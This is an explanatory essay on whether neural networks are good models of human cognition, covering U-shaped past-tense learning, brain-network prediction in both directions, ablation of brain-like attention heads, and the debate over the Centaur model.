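Many English-speaking children first say "went", later sometimes say "goed", and then return to "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning because the child's accuracy falls and then rises again. The usual explanation was that a child first memorises "went" as a separate word, then discovers the rule of adding "-ed" and applies it too widely.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that followed the same curve without containing any such rule. A single layer of adjustable weights connected the sounds of a verb to the sounds of its past tense. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 more, so that four-fifths of the verbs were regular. The network immediately started adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had got right before, but it recovered with further training.

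A much smaller learner can show how this happens. Give each verb a weight of its own, and let all the verbs share one more. If the sum of the two is above zero, the learner adds "-ed", and if it is below zero, the learner uses the irregular form. The targets are 1 and −1, and training follows the delta rule. After practice on "go" alone, both weights are −0.5. Now add eight regular verbs and train on all nine together, with a learning rate of 0.1:

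| Passes through all nine verbs | Shared weight | Own weight of "go" | Output for "go" | Output for "go" without the early practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 (went) | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.20 (goed) | 0.60 (goed) |
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.73 | −0.03 (went) | 0.30 (goed) |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.99 | −0.29 (went) | −0.06 (went) |
| 20 | 0.70 | −1.54 | −0.84 (went) | −0.78 (went) |

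The eight regular verbs push the shared weight up together, and "went" turns into "goed" on the first pass. But the weight that belongs to "go" alone never moves towards "-ed". In this learner the regular form displaces "went" without erasing what the learner knew about that particular verb. (Rumelhart and McClelland's network had no weight reserved for each verb, so it could have suffered more damage than this.)

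In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the sudden change in the training words had produced the network's curve. The last column illustrates their objection. When the small learner trains on all nine verbs from the start, it gets "go" wrong at first and right later, with no early period of correct answers. Pinker and Prince also thought the network's systematic errors showed that one mechanism could not handle both kinds of verb. They proposed a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones.

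In 1992, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested the children's side of the comparison using the recorded speech of 83 children. The typical child made errors like "goed" in only about 2.5 per cent of irregular past forms. Nor did the errors increase when regular verbs became a larger share of what children heard or said, as the network's explanation would require. A child who uses the correct form 39 times out of 40 has not lost it, although an average over many verbs and years could hide a few weeks in which a child mostly said "goed". Marcus and colleagues suggested that children sometimes fail to recall "went" and apply the regular rule instead, and concluded that children's grammar contained nothing faulty for them to unlearn.

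Later networks did better. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained one that handled regular and irregular verbs, coped with verbs it had not met, and needed no built-in knowledge of English sounds. They say it answers many, but not all, of Pinker and Prince's objections. Its accuracy on individual irregular verbs also rose and fell during training, as children's does. Corkery and colleagues (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, accepted that such networks had overcome many of the old problems, but found too little evidence to call them good models of how people inflect words. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, has since found the same curve in networks trained on much simpler, artificial problems with known regular and exceptional solutions. The networks could partly learn the exceptions, drift back towards the regular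 pattern, and then recover.

A rule backed by memory and a network with shared weights can both produce a U-shaped curve, so we cannot tell from the curve which of them a child has. The rate and timing of the errors were more informative, and Rumelhart and McClelland had not designed the network to match those.

### Comparing mistakes

Any method that works will give the correct answer, so two learners that are usually right may have little else in common, but mistakes vary more from one method to another. In Spanish, the odd stem of *tengo* ("I have") recurs throughout the present subjunctive, as in *tenga*, but not in *tienes* ("you have"). Neither sound nor meaning explains this pattern. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) tested transformers on the invented verbs from an earlier experiment with people. The networks over-extended the pattern and people underlearned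 it, so they erred in opposite directions.

Better performance can make a network less like us. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared vision networks with primates on three benchmarks. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also matched primates' perception and brain activity more closely. As accuracy reached or passed the human level, the match stopped improving and in some cases got worse. Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks use visual strategies that primates do not.

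However, different mistakes don't always mean different abilities. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes how dogs failed a standard test of keeping track of a hidden object because they followed the container that had held it. Other tests now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. Language models have a similar handicap in arithmetic. They receive text in tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token, so a sum like 100100100 + 999999 is split in unhelpful places. Their arithmetic improves greatly when researchers reduce this problem. A person reading numbers split this way might also do badly, so comparing mistakes is fair only if both learners face the same task.

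### Prediction in both directions

Researchers also compare activity inside networks and brains. They show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, then use the activity of the network's units to predict how the monkey's neurons respond. The best networks account for about half of the variation in neurons' responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area that helps primates recognise objects, so scientists have often called these networks brain-like.

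A network can predict brain activity well and still contain much that the brain lacks. Suppose a network has two units, and a neuron's activity always equals that of the first. The network then predicts the neuron perfectly. But predicting the units from the neuron works only for the first unit, so the average score in that direction is 50 per cent.

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar used network units to predict the responses of neurons, and neurons to predict the responses of network units. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object against various backgrounds, and 300 more in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. An earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques as they told such objects apart. The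 networks that best predicted the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions, so the method alone does not create the imbalance.

They conclude that networks recognise objects partly by means the brain may not use. The recordings came from only one brain area, though, so some of the units that could not be predicted from the recorded neurons could correspond to activity elsewhere in the brain. The units that could be predicted were better at predicting which objects people and monkeys would confuse, so the comparison with primates holds better for those units than for the rest of the network. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) independently recommends mapping in both directions between model and brain, because a good model should pass the same test that one animal's brain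 passes when compared with another's.

The imbalance also depends on training. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a vision network with a penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer independent patterns. No brain data entered the training. The neurons then explained 29 per cent of the variation in the network's units, up from 12. To judge both directions together, they used

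combined score = 2 × forward × reverse ÷ (forward + reverse)

which is low if either direction is low. It rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. With a reverse score of 29, a combined score of 31 implies a forward score of about 33, and the forward score had been higher before. Some of the new balance therefore came from predicting neurons less well. A network with fewer independent patterns may also just be easier to predict from a limited number of neurons, whether or not it has become more like a brain.

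### Removing the parts that resemble a brain

Prediction in either direction shows only that two kinds of activity vary together. To test whether the brain-like parts of a network contribute to its performance, researchers can remove them. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The first model they studied, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, has 5,120 attention heads.

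The task was to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. People saw icons while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity and a camera followed their eyes. The models read words or symbols instead. For each of the 28 pairs of the eight patterns, the researchers measured how much the brain signal differed between the two patterns, and did the same with the output of each head in the models. They counted a head as brain-like if the pairs that differed most in the brain signal also differed most in the head's output.

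They then set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, starting with the most brain-like, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number at random. For comparison they also ranked heads by how much each contributed to the right answer, and by how well each represented the abstract pattern regardless of wording. These are averages over 17 models:

| Heads removed first | Largest drop in accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
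|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the right answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Those that best represent the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Those most like the brain signal | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the heads in the first row was always likely to do the most harm, because the researchers chose them for their effect on this task. Random removal is the fairer comparison. Removing the brain-like heads did more harm than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, so they did matter somewhat, and the paper's subtitle, "Not the Ones that Compute", is a little too strong. But resemblance to the brain was a poor guide to a head's importance, since the two were at most slightly correlated in every model.

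A model's attention can resemble people's gaze without contributing much to its answers. One group of heads attends mainly to the odd item out, such as the B in AAABAAA, and people tended to look there too. This match held in all 17 models. But when Pinier and colleagues removed 800 of these heads from the large Llama model, its accuracy fell only from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, while removing 800 random heads usually took it below 50. They suggest that attention to the odd item may be a by-product, because every head has to attend to something even if its output hardly affects the answer. It isn't clear why people looked at the odd item either, because in five of the eight patterns it is also the answer.

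Removal also has weaknesses. If two heads do the same job, removing one may change nothing. The brain data were a single averaged signal from the front of the scalp, and Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that other signals might single out other heads. They cite two studies with results more favourable to the comparison. In one, training models to make poor predictions of brain activity made them worse at other tasks. In the other, units chosen with a test neuroscientists use to find language areas were important to the model and more brain-like than random units. Pinier and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because those studies chose and altered the units differently.

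A similar experiment on vision gave a clearer negative result. Some regions of the human brain respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and so do some units in neural networks. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the corresponding brain regions, so a network could predict activity in the face region without its face units.

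If some part of a model causes its human-like mistakes, removing it should make the model's answers less human-like, whatever happens to accuracy. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which argues that people and language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning, therefore measured both accuracy and how human-like the answers were as it removed attention heads.

These experiments test networks that have already been trained, but most of the disputed comparisons are about learning. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked in the human brain for signs of the error signals that backpropagation would send. The order and location of what they found did not fit a biologically plausible version of backpropagation. They conclude that networks and brains may come to represent the world similarly but probably learn to do so by fundamentally different mechanisms. If so, we could not predict from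 even a perfect match between a trained network and an adult brain how either would respond to new training.

### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a language model that its developers presented as a general model of human cognition. They fine-tuned a Llama model on people's choices in 160 psychological experiments. In tests published in *Nature* in July 2025, it predicted the choices of new participants better than several models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

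Centaur also reproduced some human weaknesses. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a task in which people choose repeatedly between options whose chances of reward keep changing. Some participants mostly repeat whatever paid off last time, while others plan ahead, and Centaur's simulated choices showed the same split. Its average error in predicting real choices was 0.51 on the logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to giving the option a person picked a probability of about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a guess between two options. Reproducing human weaknesses is stronger evidence of a similar mechanism than giving correct answers would be, though Centaur had trained on other people's choices in similar experiments.

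Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University doubted that Centaur used the experimental instructions as a person would. According to The Brighter Side's *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, they tested it on four tasks and altered the input in three ways. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the record of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. If Centaur depended on understanding the task, its predictions should have fallen to chance in the first two cases, and it should have answered "J" in the third.

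Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or false ones. Given only past choices, it beat them on two. In an email to Live Science for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compared Centaur to an over-prepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers.

The record of past choices probably explains this. People tend to repeat or alternate their responses, so someone's last few choices help to predict the next one even if the question is missing. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reached a similar conclusion with separate tests. Centaur beat specialised models when it was given no task, but did worse than them on some other tasks when it had no record of past choices.

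Centaur's defenders have some good answers to this. Its predictions were significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it did make some use of them. Requiring its performance to fall to chance was also too strict, because people tend to repeat their choices and a good model should pick that up. The results with the false instructions are even harder to interpret. The record still contained the choices of people who had never seen the order to answer "J", so a sensible reader would have concluded that the participant was ignoring it. The developers also reported that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but those of artificial players with matching statistics with only 35 per cent. People in the original study were also worse at predicting the artificial players, and a model that relied only on general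 statistical patterns would have no obvious reason to show the same difference.

These answers defend Centaur better as a predictor of behaviour than as a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and that the same method would probably fit any data with enough regularity, including data that no human produced. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind, such as a small working memory, and behaves very implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. The developers' result with artificial players doesn't answer this objection, because it shows what Centaur learned from human data, not how it arrives at a prediction.

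### Predictions that could have failed

A comparison is more credible if it predicts a result that nobody used to make it. In Rubruck and colleagues' experiment on sorting bugs, the effect of training order was therefore better evidence than the match in average accuracy.

The best example comes from vision. Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design artificial, texture-like images that should excite chosen sites in a monkey's brain more than any natural picture. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the sites fired 39 per cent above their natural maximum. Nobody had recorded responses like these before, so the network could not have copied them. The result shows that the comparison between network and brain holds beyond the pictures that suggested it, but not that the two compute in the same way.

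Ordinary tests often can't distinguish rival models because all the models pass. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute gives the example of reading digits, which people and models all do almost perfectly. In a review announced in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*, Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte recommend looking for "controversial" stimuli, for which competing models make different predictions. If one model reads an image as a 3 and another reads it as a 7, people's answers can show which model is closer to human vision.

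Researchers rarely test comparisons between human and network learning this way. They could test the parallel between extinction and fine-tuning, which predicts that unusual wording should revive a hidden fact more readily. Rival explanations would not obviously predict this, so either outcome would be informative.

### What a likeness in function can still tell

Some researchers think that a comparison can be useful without a shared mechanism. Voudouris and colleagues argue that cognition can arise in many differently built systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. They mention studies of bees, octopuses and even slime moulds. If two systems this different share an ability, their materials cannot explain the similarity, which may show what any system needs to have that ability. Rothschild's account of learning as error correction is most persuasive when read this way.

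The past tense gives this defence some support. A learner who meets many regular verbs and a few irregular ones has to generalise the pattern while keeping the exceptions, and one who generalises too freely will say "goed". This is true whether the learner uses a rule or shared weights, so "goed" is good evidence of a risk common to both mechanisms but does little to show which one the learner uses. The two sides also agree, for different reasons, that "went" need not disappear while the child is saying "goed".

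Centaur can be useful on the same terms. Its developers looked for choices that it predicted correctly but a simpler theory did not, and used them to revise the theory. The revised theory, in which people combine several rules of thumb, fitted the data better than the alternatives. Using Centaur this way doesn't require believing that it thinks like a person, because the revised theory has to be tested separately.

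Similarity in function is much less reliable for predicting the effects of further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed with a bilingual model that even two neural networks with almost identical answers can respond very differently to retraining. A person and a network that give the same answers could easily differ more, so researchers have to test the network itself to find out whether retraining will bring back an old behaviour.
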